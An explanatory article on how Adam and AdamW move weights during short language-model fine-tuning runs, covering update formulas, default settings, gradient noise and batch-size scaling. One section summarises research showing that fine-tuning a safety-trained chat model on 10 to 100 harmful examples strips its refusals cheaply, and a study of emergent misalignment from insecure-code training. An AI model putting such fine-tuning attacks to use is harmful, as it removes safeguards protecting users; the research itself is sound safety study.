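# How Adam and AdamW behave in small-data fine-tuning of language models

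## Adam, AdamW and the small fine-tuning run

Adam, short for adaptive moment estimation, is an optimizer, an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights, or parameters, during training. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced it in *Adam* as a general-purpose method. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) revised it in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, and their version, AdamW, differs from Adam in one term. AdamW is now the default in widely used software for fine-tuning language models. Fine-tuning, as Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning* defines it, continues the training of a large pretrained model on a smaller dataset specific to a task or domain. (Hugging Face is a company whose open-source libraries many researchers use for this work.) The procedure is the same as in the original training, except that the weights do not start out random.

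### What happens in one training step

At each point in a text, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training compares those probabilities with a real text from the dataset, and the *loss* measures the mismatch. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.105, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a whole text:

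```
loss = − sum over all tokens of log p(token | all earlier tokens)
```

This formula appears in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for the supervised fine-tuning tool in its TRL library. When each example pairs a prompt with a completion, the tool by default counts only the completion's tokens in the loss, so the model learns to write the answer but not the question.

The *gradient* contains one number for each weight in the model. That number is a slope, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. If the slope is positive, lowering the weight slightly lowers the loss.

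Software usually calculates the gradient on a *batch*, a small group of examples, rather than on the whole dataset. It then changes the weights once, which is called an *optimizer step*. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole dataset, so a dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 10 gives 100 optimizer steps per epoch. If a batch is too big for the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), the software can process it in pieces and update the weights only after the last piece. The sample configuration in Hugging Face's tutorial processes two examples at a time and accumulates eight such pieces, so each optimizer step uses a batch of 16.

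The *learning rate* is a multiplier on the step. In plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, with w for a weight, g for its gradient and lr for the learning rate, one step is:

```
w ← w − lr × g
```

If a weight is 0.02, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.001, a step of plain gradient descent lowers the weight by 0.0005, to 0.0195. With a gradient of 5, the weight would fall ten times as far, to 0.015. The learning rate alone therefore does not determine the size of the change. The *nominal learning rate* is the peak value stated in a configuration or paper, and the *effective update* is the change that an optimizer step makes to a weight.

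The learning rate is described as "peak" because it usually varies during a run. Separate software, called the scheduler, updates it after every step. According to Hugging Face's *Optimizers and schedulers*, the model processes a batch, the software computes the loss and then the gradient, the optimizer changes the weights, the scheduler sets the next learning rate, and the software clears the old gradient before the next batch.

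### Adam and AdamW, line by line

Adam replaces the raw gradient with a ratio of two running averages, and it keeps a separate pair of averages for every weight. At step number t, Kingma and Ba's algorithm does the following for each weight:

```
1.  m ← beta1 × m + (1 − beta1) × g
2.  v ← beta2 × v + (1 − beta2) × g²
3.  m_hat = m / (1 − beta1^t)
4.  v_hat = v / (1 − beta2^t)
5.  w ← w − lr × m_hat / (√v_hat + epsilon)
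```

Line 1 updates the *first moment*, a running average of the gradient. The setting beta1 controls how quickly old gradients fade. At the usual value of 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it has a weight of 0.09, and the weight keeps shrinking by 10% with each step back.

Line 2 does the same for the squared gradient to give the *second moment*, v. Squaring removes the sign, so v reflects only how large the gradients have been. The usual beta2 is 0.999, so the newest squared gradient has a weight of only one thousandth. The average therefore covers roughly the last thousand steps, which is longer than many small fine-tuning runs.

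Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Lines 3 and 4 apply a *bias correction* to fix this. Suppose the first gradient is 0.002. Line 1 produces 0.0002, a tenth of the right value, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 brings back 0.002. Line 2 produces 0.000000004, and dividing by 1 − 0.999 gives 0.000004, which is 0.002 squared. As t grows, beta1^t and beta2^t shrink towards zero, so the corrections have less and less effect.

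Line 5 changes the weight. The first moment gives the direction, and dividing by the square root of the second moment removes the typical size of the gradient. Multiplying every gradient in the run by the same constant therefore leaves the updates almost unchanged. *Epsilon* is a small constant that keeps the result of the division from becoming too large when v_hat is close to zero. It also shrinks the update when gradients are about the size of epsilon or smaller.

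AdamW keeps lines 1 to 4 and adds a term to line 5:

```
w ← w − η × ( lr × m_hat / (√v_hat + epsilon) + λ × w )
```

Here η is the scheduler's multiplier and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The new term, λ × w, pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Loshchilov and Hutter call this *decoupled weight decay* because the term bypasses the two running averages. Common implementations of Adam had instead added it to the gradient before the rescaling.

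The software version differs from the published one in a detail that is easy to miss. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from the framework on which Hugging Face's training tools run, has this update:

```
w ← w − lr × λ × w − lr × m_hat / (√v_hat + epsilon)
```

PyTorch multiplies the weight decay λ by the learning rate, but the 2017 formula does not, so a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks the weights by very different amounts in the two versions.

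### Default settings

Kingma and Ba recommended a learning rate of 0.001, a beta1 of 0.9, a beta2 of 0.999 and an epsilon of 1e-8 as good defaults for the problems they had tested, which included logistic regression and networks trained from scratch. The main fine-tuning libraries keep the beta and epsilon values but use a lower learning rate. Hugging Face sets it to 5e-5 in Transformers, its general library, and 2e-5 in TRL, which are 20 and 50 times smaller. Fine-tuning starts with weights that already work, so there is less reason to move them in large steps.

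| Source | Learning rate | beta1 | beta2 | Epsilon | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingma and Ba, Adam | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1e-8 | none |
| PyTorch, AdamW | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1e-8 | 0.01 |
| Hugging Face, Transformers 5.12 | 5e-5 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1e-8 | 0 |
| Hugging Face, TRL 1.12 | 2e-5 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1e-8 | 0 |

TRL's remaining defaults are fairly typical of a small run: a batch of 8 examples per GPU, three epochs, and a learning rate that falls linearly from the start, with no warm-up. TRL also clips the gradient, scaling it down whenever its overall length exceeds 1.

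Other libraries use different defaults. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* lowers beta2 to 0.95 and cites community best practice as the reason. The optimizer library optimi sets AdamW's beta2 to 0.99 and its epsilon to 1e-6, a hundred times the usual value. Even within the table, PyTorch's AdamW applies some weight decay by default when called directly, while Hugging Face's trainer applies none. "AdamW with default settings" is therefore incomplete unless the paper also names the library, and preferably the version.

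Many small runs leave the original weights alone. Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*, freezes them and trains two thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix, then adds the product of the two to the frozen matrix. The thin dimension is called the rank. For a square matrix 4,096 wide and a rank of 8, the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, against about 16.8 million in the full matrix. One motive was to save memory, since Adam stores two running averages for every weight it trains. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) and reported that it cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and GPU memory by a factor of three, compared with fine-tuning all of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with Adam. With LoRA, the optimizer updates the thin matrices, so its learning rate is not comparable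 with one for the full weights. Hugging Face suggests about 1e-4 for LoRA, five times TRL's ordinary default.

### Safety fine-tuning experiments

A *safety fine-tuning experiment* trains a model on some dataset and then checks whether refusals, honesty or other safety-relevant behaviour has changed. In one of several such experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used AdamW to fine-tune all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before and after training, GPT-4 graded the model's replies to 330 other harmful instructions from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after training on 10 examples, and to 80.0% after 100. Many studies report a closely related figure, the *attack success rate*,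 which is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing.

The 10-example run used a batch size of 10 for five epochs, so it took five optimizer steps. By the same calculation, the 100-example run took 50 steps.

A run can be short even on a larger dataset. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, here writing insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated prompts. They trained 12 open models with LoRA at rank 32, and trained each a second time on secure code for comparison. Every run used 5,400 examples for one epoch in batches of 128, which took only 43 steps.

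These runs are short mostly for practical reasons. Researchers often want to find out how little data is enough to change a model, so they choose small datasets. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples by hand for another of their experiments. Small runs are also cheap. Their 10-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, cost less than $0.20. When a dataset has thousands of examples, a large batch size keeps the run to a few dozen updates. Studies of this kind commonly train for tens to hundreds of steps.

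Qi and colleagues took their five-step result as a hint that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. That may be right, but the number of steps is weak evidence for it, because five steps can move the weights a little or a lot. Neither the step count nor the nominal learning rate of 5e-5 directly gives the distance moved.

Some researchers do attempt the conversion. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to prevent emergent misalignment, used a learning rate that fell linearly from 7.5e-5 to zero for its one-epoch runs. For longer runs it switched to a constant 3.75e-5 to keep the first-epoch updates roughly comparable in size. Halving the rate makes sense because a rate that falls linearly to zero averages half its starting value. The paper's conclusions do not depend on this match.

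The calculation uses a made-up run with 1,000 training examples, a batch size of 8 and three epochs, which makes 125 optimizer steps per epoch and 375 in all. AdamW updates every weight in the model, with a beta1 of 0.9, a beta2 of 0.999, an epsilon of 1e-8 and a nominal learning rate of 1e-5. The batch size and number of epochs are TRL's defaults on one GPU, and the learning rate is half of TRL's default. A typical weight in this model has an absolute value of 0.02. Real weights vary a good deal, but a fixed figure makes it possible to express a change as a fraction of the weight's size.

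A methods section would describe this run by its learning rate (1e-5), batch size (8) and number of epochs (3). To judge the result, a reader also needs the *total movement*, which is the distance between the weights before the first of the 375 steps and the weights after the last.

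## How far one Adam step moves the weights

The total movement of the example run is the sum of its 375 steps, so the calculation starts with the size of one step. Take any run and multiply every gradient in it by the same positive constant c. The first moment is a weighted average of gradients, so it grows by a factor of c. The second moment averages their squares, so it grows by c², and its square root by c. The bias corrections depend only on the step number. In the update, the two factors cancel:

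```
(c × m_hat) / √(c² × v_hat) = m_hat / √v_hat
```

Kingma and Ba give this argument in one line. The property, called *gradient-scale invariance*, holds for the whole run. The first update is the same with or without c, so the weights after it are the same too. The next gradient is therefore again exactly c times the unscaled one, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The constant can differ from weight to weight because Adam keeps separate averages for each weight.

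Multiplying the loss by c scales the gradients but not epsilon, which has little effect while gradients are far above 1e-8. AdamW's decoupled weight decay also does not depend on c. Older implementations add the decay to the gradient, so multiplying the loss by 10 makes the decay ten times weaker relative to the loss gradient.

### The first step

At step 1 the corrected first moment is simply the gradient g, and the root of the corrected second moment is g without its sign. Dividing one by the other leaves only plus or minus one:

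```
first update = lr × g / (|g| + epsilon) ≈ lr × sign(g)
```

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1e-3 and another has a gradient of 1e-6. At the example run's learning rate of 1e-5, Adam moves the first weight by 1.00e-5 and the second by 0.99e-5, which is 1% smaller because of epsilon. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate would move them by 1e-8 and 1e-11. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent would move the first weight as far as Adam does, but the second by only 1e-8.

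A step of 1e-5 is one part in 2,000 of a typical weight of 0.02. On the first step, every weight with a gradient well above epsilon moves by this amount, whatever the batch contains. A batch of recipes and a batch of harmful requests push the weights in different directions, but the first step is equally long for both. A study that scores harm by gradient size therefore measures something that Adam largely removes from the update.

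### Loss weights and clipping

Multiplying the whole loss by 10 is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 10 in plain gradient descent, but it has no effect in Adam. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) trains one model on several tasks, each with its own Adam optimizer. Because scaling one task's gradients is ineffective in this setup, the paper's experiments scale the learning rates instead.

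Summing the loss over tokens, rather than averaging it, also makes no difference to Adam if every batch has the same number of tokens. If the number varies, the gradient's scale factor changes from step to step and Adam cancels it only approximately. Training with 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent very small gradients, commonly uses a related trick. The software multiplies the loss by a large constant to keep the gradients in range, and the optimizer later divides them by the same constant (Blake, Orr and Luschi, 2023, *Unit Scaling*). Adam could skip the division if it were not for epsilon and clipping.

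Changing the relative weight of two loss terms can reverse the direction of Adam's first step. Suppose a run trains on a new task and also on some refusal examples, with a separate loss for each. For one model weight, the task gradient is 0.001 and the refusal gradient is −0.0004. If both losses count equally, the sum is 0.0006 and the first step lowers the model weight. If the refusal loss counts three times, the sum is −0.0002 and the first step raises it. In both cases, the step size is the full learning rate. Doubling both loss weights would change neither step.

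If only one term of the loss affects a parameter, that term's loss weight cancels in Adam's update to the parameter, even when the relative weights of the terms change. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives this result for networks with a shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. Under Adam, the loss weights cancel in the heads and affect only the body. Fine-tuning a language model usually trains no separate heads, so the relative loss weights affect nearly every trained parameter.

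Gradient clipping rescales too. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, write the usual kind as a formula, with the length taken over all weights at once:

```
clipped g = g × min(1, 1 / length of g)
```

In plain gradient descent, clipping the gradient caps the size of the step, and the effect can be large. Orvieto and Gower trained a 160-million-parameter language model from scratch and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). Gradient descent with momentum reached 53.6 without clipping and 37.8 with it.

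Gradient clipping cannot cap the size of an Adam step. It has no effect on the first update, beyond epsilon, because the scaling factor cancels. If every gradient in the run is longer than 1, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.1 multiplies them all by 0.1 and leaves the updates unchanged. Clipping can, however, change how much one batch counts relative to the others. Suppose that the gradients in the example run are steady and have a length of 1, except at step 200, where an odd batch produces a gradient 50 times as long. Without clipping, that step moves the weights by about 1.5 learning rates. The squared spike then stays in the second moment, so the updates at step 250 are only 0.30 of a learning rate. With clipping, the spike is no longer than its neighbours and every step keeps its full size, so the weights move further over the run.

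### Steady gradients and noisy ones

Even with constant settings, different weights can move very different distances, because their gradients differ in consistency. Kingma and Ba call the ratio m_hat / √v_hat a signal-to-noise ratio, while admitting that this stretches the term. Balles and Hennig (2018), in *Dissecting Adam*, made the reading more explicit by rewriting the ratio:

```
m / √v = sign(m) × 1 / √( 1 + (v − m²) / m² )
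```

Adam's m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square, so v − m² estimates the gradient's variance from batch to batch. The step depends on the gradient's size only relative to that variation. Orvieto and Gower showed that v − m² is exactly a variance only when beta1 equals beta2. At the default values, the two averages cover different stretches of the run, and v − m² can be negative, which makes the step longer than the learning rate.

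If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, the variance is zero and the weight moves by the full learning rate each time. At the other extreme is pure noise, where each batch gives an independent gradient of typical size s, positive as often as negative. The second moment settles near s². The first moment averages positive and negative values that partly cancel, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, give the factor by which it shrinks:

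```
typical size of m = s × √( (1 − beta1) / (1 + beta1) ) = s × √(0.1 / 1.9) ≈ 0.23 × s
```

Pure noise moves a weight by about 0.23 of the learning rate per step, compared with the full learning rate for a steady gradient. The gap widens over a run because steady steps add up, while noisy ones mostly cancel. With a constant learning rate of 1e-5, a steady gradient moves a weight by 375 × 1e-5 = 0.00375 in 375 steps, which is 19% of a typical weight of 0.02. Pure noise produces a random walk, whose distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over the same 375 steps, it moves the weight by about √375 ≈ 19 times the learning rate, or 0.00019, which is 1% of the weight.

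Multiplying 0.23 by √375 gives about 4 learning rates, which is too low because consecutive updates share most of their gradients and so tend to point the same way for several steps. The weights a gradient gets in the first moment shrink with each step and add up to 1, so each gradient contributes about one full learning rate over the whole run. The random cancellation is among these contributions rather than among the updates.

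Most weights lie between the two extremes. Balles and Hennig studied how much an optimizer should damp a step based on the sign of a noisy gradient, and found that the ideal amount is close to what Adam applies. The values in the table are for Gaussian noise, and the last two columns are fractions of the learning rate.

| Noise relative to the steady part | Chance that one batch has the right sign | Ideal damping | Adam's average movement per step |
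|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the steady part is barely visible in any one batch, but it moves the weight by a tenth of the learning rate per step and overtakes the random walk after about 100 steps. By step 375, it has moved the weight by about 37 times the learning rate, compared with 19 times for the noise.

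How noisy are real gradients? Zhou and colleagues tracked Adam's ratio while pretraining a model with 160 million parameters, while fine-tuning one with a billion on example answers, and while training another billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In all three, the distribution across weights stayed close to the one that pure noise would produce, both early and late in training. When both betas are 0.9, that distribution implies an average update of about 0.18 of the learning rate. (The 0.23 above is a root mean square, which is always a little higher than the plain average.)

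Another, indirect check of the figure used a model with 20 million parameters and replaced the varying ratio with a constant, so that Adam takes steps of one fixed size. At a beta of 0.9, the constants that best preserved Adam's optimal range of learning rates correspond to steps of 0.15 to 0.19 times the learning rate.

For an ordinary run, then, a fifth of the learning rate is a better guess for the typical step than the full learning rate. This estimate may not apply to a small experiment, because Zhou and colleagues set the two betas equal, which few small runs do, and much of the noise came from random batches. In the 10-example experiment by Qi and colleagues, each batch was the entire dataset, so the gradient changed only because the weights did. The five steps were therefore probably much closer to the full learning rate.

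To measure how much of Adam's success comes from the sign alone, Orvieto and Gower trained the same 160-million-parameter model with Signum, an optimizer that moves every weight by exactly one learning rate in the direction of the first moment's sign. Signum closed 96% of the perplexity gap between gradient descent with momentum and Adam. Adam was still clearly faster, reaching the same result with three quarters of the training budget. At least in training from scratch, most of Adam's advantage over gradient descent with momentum therefore comes from the sign, and the rest comes from the damping.

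### When gradients change size during a run

Rescaling the gradients leaves Adam's step unchanged only if the factor is the same at every step. If the gradients grow or shrink partway through training, the two moments adjust at different speeds and the factor no longer cancels. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) defines the memory length of the second moment as 1 / (1 − beta2). This is 1,000 steps at the default beta2 of 0.999 and 20 steps at 0.95, whatever the batch size. The same formula gives 10 steps for the first moment at the default beta1 of 0.9.

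Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, worked out what the mismatch does while a gradient keeps its sign. Leaving out some smaller terms, the update in units of the learning rate is:

```
sign(g) × ( 1 + (memory of v − memory of m) × d )
```

Here d is the relative change in the gradient's size per step. If gradients shrink by 0.01% per step, d is −0.0001, and at the default betas the update drops to 1 − 990 × 0.0001, or about 0.90. Multiplying all gradients by a fixed factor leaves d at zero, so the update doesn't change, which is the same invariance as before. Setting the betas equal removes this term, but past gradients still affect the update in other ways.

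To see how much the term matters, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and split Adam's updates into parts. With both betas at 0.9, the sign accounted for 98% of the update. At the default 0.9 and 0.999, the sign accounted for 42% and the mismatch for 45%. These percentages may not carry over to a language model, because the network was tiny and trained on all its data at once, and the measurement covered only weights whose gradients had kept the same sign for 1,000 steps. They do show that the mismatch can contribute as much to the update as the sign does at the default settings.

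Growing gradients make the steps too long. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a system trains on data from its own attempts and the objective can change abruptly. They derived the size of the update after a long steady run in which the gradient suddenly becomes k times as large. On the nth step after the jump, in learning rates, it is:

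```
( beta1^n + k × (1 − beta1^n) ) / √( beta2^n + k² × (1 − beta2^n) )
```

When the gradient jumps a hundredfold at the default betas, the first step afterwards is about 3.2 learning rates long. Kingma and Ba give that figure, the square root of 10, as the upper limit for any step, but it applies only to a single large gradient after many zeros. If the gradients stay large, the first moment approaches its new level much faster than the second, and by the twelfth step the formula gives 6.6 learning rates.

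Ellis and colleagues addressed this by resetting the step counter each time the objective changed, so that the bias correction took effect again. On ten Atari games, the reset raised the median score of one standard learning method from 29% to 66% of human level. It also acts like a learning-rate schedule, so preventing oversized steps may not explain the whole gain. *Adafactor* (2018), a paper on a memory-saving optimizer, provides separate evidence from translation models. At a beta2 of 0.999, training without a warm-up was unstable and the updates were larger than intended, although the paper cautions that this does not prove the larger updates caused the instability.

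Large steps are less of a risk in a short fine-tuning run. After only 200 steps, the second moment averages over fewer past gradients, so it responds faster to larger ones, and the same hundredfold jump produces a peak step of about 2.9 times the learning rate. Shuffling the data also makes such a jump unlikely, though it could happen if a run trains first on one kind of data and then on another.

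### After the model has fitted the data

In fine-tuning, gradients more often shrink. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability of that token. When p rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the size of this gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.01, a factor of about 100. People often claim that Adam keeps taking full-size steps after a model has fitted its data, because it divides by the size of the gradient.

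A simple case tests the claim. Let a weight's gradient be 1 for the first 10 steps and 0.01 from then on, always with the same sign. At step 100 the first moment has forgotten the early gradients and is close to 0.01. The second moment has not forgotten them. With a beta2 of 0.999, its memory is so much longer than the run that, after bias correction, it is nearly the plain average of all squared gradients so far:

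```
v_hat ≈ (10 × 1² + 90 × 0.01²) / 100 ≈ 0.1
update ≈ lr × 0.01 / √0.1 ≈ 0.03 × lr
```

So the update at step 100 is about 3% of the learning rate. With a beta2 of 0.95, the early gradients count for less, so the update is about 16%. The next table continues the calculation to the end of the example run using the exact formulas, and gives all updates as fractions of the learning rate.

| Step | beta2 = 0.999 | beta2 = 0.95 |
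|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 375 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

At the default beta2 of 0.999, the claim is wrong for a run of this length. The updates shrink almost as much as the gradients do and have barely begun to recover by the last step. They are still larger than under plain gradient descent, where they would fall to 0.01 of their original size and stay there. At a beta2 of 0.95, the claim holds after about 200 steps, when the large gradients have dropped out of the second moment. At 0.999, the updates would recover in the same way over a run of several thousand steps.

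That recovery also depends on the small gradients pointing in the same direction. Kingma and Ba expected gradients near an optimum to be mostly noise, which shrinks the steps without any schedule. They called this automatic annealing. If the gradients after step 10 are pure noise of typical size 0.01, the long-run step is 0.23 of the learning rate instead of the full learning rate, and the steps largely cancel. The weights of a model that has fitted its data may then fluctuate without moving far. They keep moving if the gradients still have a consistent direction, as happens when the model can always lower the loss a little more by becoming more confident in the training answers.

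In the steady case, with a constant learning rate, a weight moves a total of about 36 times the learning rate over 375 steps if beta2 is 0.999, and about 250 times if it is 0.95. That is a sevenfold difference with the same data and nominal learning rate. PyTorch's AdamW defaults to 0.999 and MosaicML's to 0.95.

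## Batch size, epochs and the number of steps

A run's total movement also depends on how many steps it takes, and the batch size largely sets that number. The count is:

```
batch = examples per device × accumulated pieces × devices
steps = (examples / batch, rounded up) × epochs
```

The example run's three epochs take 375 steps at a batch size of 8. At a batch size of 64, 1,000 / 64 is 15.6, so each epoch takes 16 steps, the last on 40 examples, and the run takes 48 steps. (It would take 45 with software that drops an incomplete last batch.) Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs take 43 steps because of the same rounding.

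A configuration file often lists only the number of examples per device. With 8 per GPU, the same file gives a batch of 8 and 375 steps on one GPU, but a batch of 64 and 48 steps on eight. Gradient accumulation also makes the batch larger than the listed size. If the software accumulates gradients from eight groups of 8 examples before each update, the batch is 64, although the file still lists 8. Adam gets the same gradient from accumulation as from eight GPUs, provided the software averages the groups correctly. Some hosted fine-tuning services choose the batch size themselves, so the user may not know the step count at all.

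The *summed learning rate*, which is the total of the learning rates over all steps, is roughly the furthest that one weight can move. With the same data, three epochs and a constant learning rate of 1e-5, it falls from 3.75e-3 at batch size 8 to 4.8e-4 at batch size 64. A weight pushed steadily in one direction then moves by 19% of its typical size at batch size 8, but only 2.4% at batch size 64.

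A weight with purely noisy gradients follows a random walk, so the distance it typically moves shrinks by a factor of only 2.8 instead of 7.8, from about 19 learning rates to √48 ≈ 7.

### The square-root rule

Researchers who change the batch size usually change the learning rate to compensate. The common rule is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size for plain gradient descent, and with the square root of the batch size for Adam. Going from 8 to 64 multiplies the batch size by 8, so the example run's learning rate would rise by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8, to 2.8e-5.

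The rule uses a square root because the noise in an average of independent examples shrinks with the square root of their number. Making the batch eight times as large therefore divides the noise in the gradient by about 2.8. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses this to motivate the rule for Adam, and *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule for a whole run.

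Their argument is easiest to follow for a single weight whose gradient has a constant average, a, plus noise of typical size s. If the noise is much larger than the average, the square root of Adam's second moment is about s, and each update is about lr × g / s. After k steps:

```
average distance = k × lr × a / s
random spread    = √k × lr
```

With the number of epochs fixed, a batch eight times as large divides the number of steps k by 8 and the noise s by √8. Multiplying the learning rate by √8 then keeps both the random spread and the average distance the same. The average distance stays the same because the higher learning rate and the lower noise each increase it by a factor of √8, which together offset the eightfold drop in steps.

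Besides changing the learning rate, the full rule multiplies 1 − beta1 and 1 − beta2 by 8 and divides epsilon by √8 when the batch grows by a factor of 8. The defaults of 0.9 for beta1 and 0.999 for beta2 become 0.2 and 0.992, and epsilon falls from 1e-8 to about 3.5e-9. With the default beta1, the rule can't be applied beyond a tenfold increase, because beta1 reaches zero there. Malladi and colleagues avoided this in their scaling tests by starting with a beta1 between 0.9875 and 0.999.

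The rule worked well in those tests. RoBERTa-large, a language model, had a log perplexity of 2.1, give or take 0.1, on held-out text after pretraining at each batch size from 1,024 to 8,192. Changing only the learning rate applies just part of the rule. On an image classification task, adjusting all four settings consistently preserved the results better than adjusting only some of them.

### When every batch gives nearly the same gradient

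The derivation assumes that noise dominates the gradient. Malladi and colleagues checked this on image networks and found that it held for small batches, but held for large batches only towards the end of training.

McCandlish and colleagues define the *gradient noise scale* as the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise in the batch's gradient is about as large as the average gradient. When the batch size is far above the noise scale, two random batches give almost the same gradient. In a language model they trained from scratch on varied text, the noise scale was about 1,000 tokens early on and averaged 150,000 over the run.

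"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" interprets the noise scale as a measure of how diverse the data are for the model, and small safety datasets are often not diverse at all. Suppose all 1,000 examples in a dataset pair a harmful request with an answer that opens in the same compliant way. For many weights, nearly every example then pushes in the same direction. A batch of 8 already gives a fairly clean gradient, and a batch of 64 has little noise left to remove. Adam takes close to full-size steps at both batch sizes, so the larger batch gives fewer steps per epoch, and each is hardly any longer.

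The table shows how far the square-root rule falls short. It gives the average distance a weight travels, in units of the original learning rate, 1e-5, and assumes a constant learning rate and a second moment that has settled.

| Noise relative to the steady part, at batch 8 | Batch 8, 375 steps | Batch 64, 48 steps, same rate | Batch 64, rate × 2.8 | Factor needed to match batch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
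| 0 | 375 | 48 | 136 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 265 | 45 | 128 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 119 | 33 | 93 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 37 | 13 | 37 | 2.9 |

When the noise is ten times the steady part, the rule restores the distance almost exactly. Without noise, it restores only 36% of the distance, and the weight moves by 6.8% of its size instead of 19%. Matching the distance would then take a learning rate 7.8 times as high, which is close to what the proportional rule for plain gradient descent gives.

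The square-root rule is also less accurate on small datasets for a purely statistical reason. The noise variance falls in proportion to 1/B, where B is the batch size, only if the dataset is much larger than the batch. McCandlish and colleagues note that in an ordinary epoch, which uses each example once, the variance is proportional to 1/B − 1/D, where D is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples the difference is slight. With 100 examples, raising the batch size from 8 to 64 cuts the variance by a factor of 20, whereas 1/B scaling would give a factor of 8. If the batch is the whole dataset, as in the 10-example run by Qi and colleagues, the variance is zero and there is no noise for the rule to correct for.

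Anyone running an experiment can measure the noise scale from gradient lengths at two batch sizes, because the average squared length depends on the batch in a known way:

```
average squared length at batch B = G² + V / B
```

G is the length of the noise-free gradient and V is the total variance per example. If the squared length of the measured gradient averages 2.0 at batch 8 and 1.125 at batch 64, then G² is 1, V is 8 and the noise scale is 8 examples. On average, such a run falls in the table's second row, where the square-root rule recovers about half of the distance. Gradient accumulation provides both lengths with almost no extra computation, one from each piece and one from the accumulated batch. The estimate is noisy, so it needs averaging over many steps, and it gives one figure for the whole model even though Adam treats each weight separately.

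### Small batches tuned for the lowest loss

So far the aim has been to keep the movement the same. Most research on batch size instead aims for the lowest loss, and the learning rates that achieve it follow a different pattern.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained a 30-million-parameter model from scratch on 600 million tokens at each of seven batch sizes between 1 and 4,096. At each size they searched over the learning rate, beta1 and beta2 together. Adam and the three other optimizers all did best at the smallest batch size, where results were also least sensitive to badly chosen settings. Adam's best learning rate rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, where the square-root rule would give a factor of 32. Tuning each batch size for the lowest loss therefore did not equalise the movement of the weights.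 The batch-1 run took 1,024 times as many steps as the batch-1,024 run at about a third of the learning rate, so its summed learning rate was roughly 340 times as large.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used LoRA to train nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customer datasets. Each run was one epoch of 5,000 examples, with batch sizes from 8 (625 steps) to 64 (79 steps). In the smaller Qwen models, the best learning rate rose by about 17% with each doubling of the batch size, compared with 41% under the square-root rule. In the Llama models it did not rise at all. Smaller batches reached a lower loss, which the researchers attribute to the extra steps.

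Batch size accounted for at most 7% of the variation in final loss, while the choice of dataset accounted for 56 to 87%. However, the datasets were very different from one another. A difference in batch size could easily matter more when researchers compare two versions of the same dataset, as is common in safety work.

Pretraining studies disagree about the square-root rule. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), a learning rate tuned at one batch size carried over to others only when it was scaled by this rule. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025), when the batch size grew during training, a fixed learning rate gave a lower loss than one that followed the rule. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best learning rate may start to fall once the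 batch size exceeds the noise scale. These results don't provide a dependable formula for small fine-tuning runs, so a short search over learning rates is safer.

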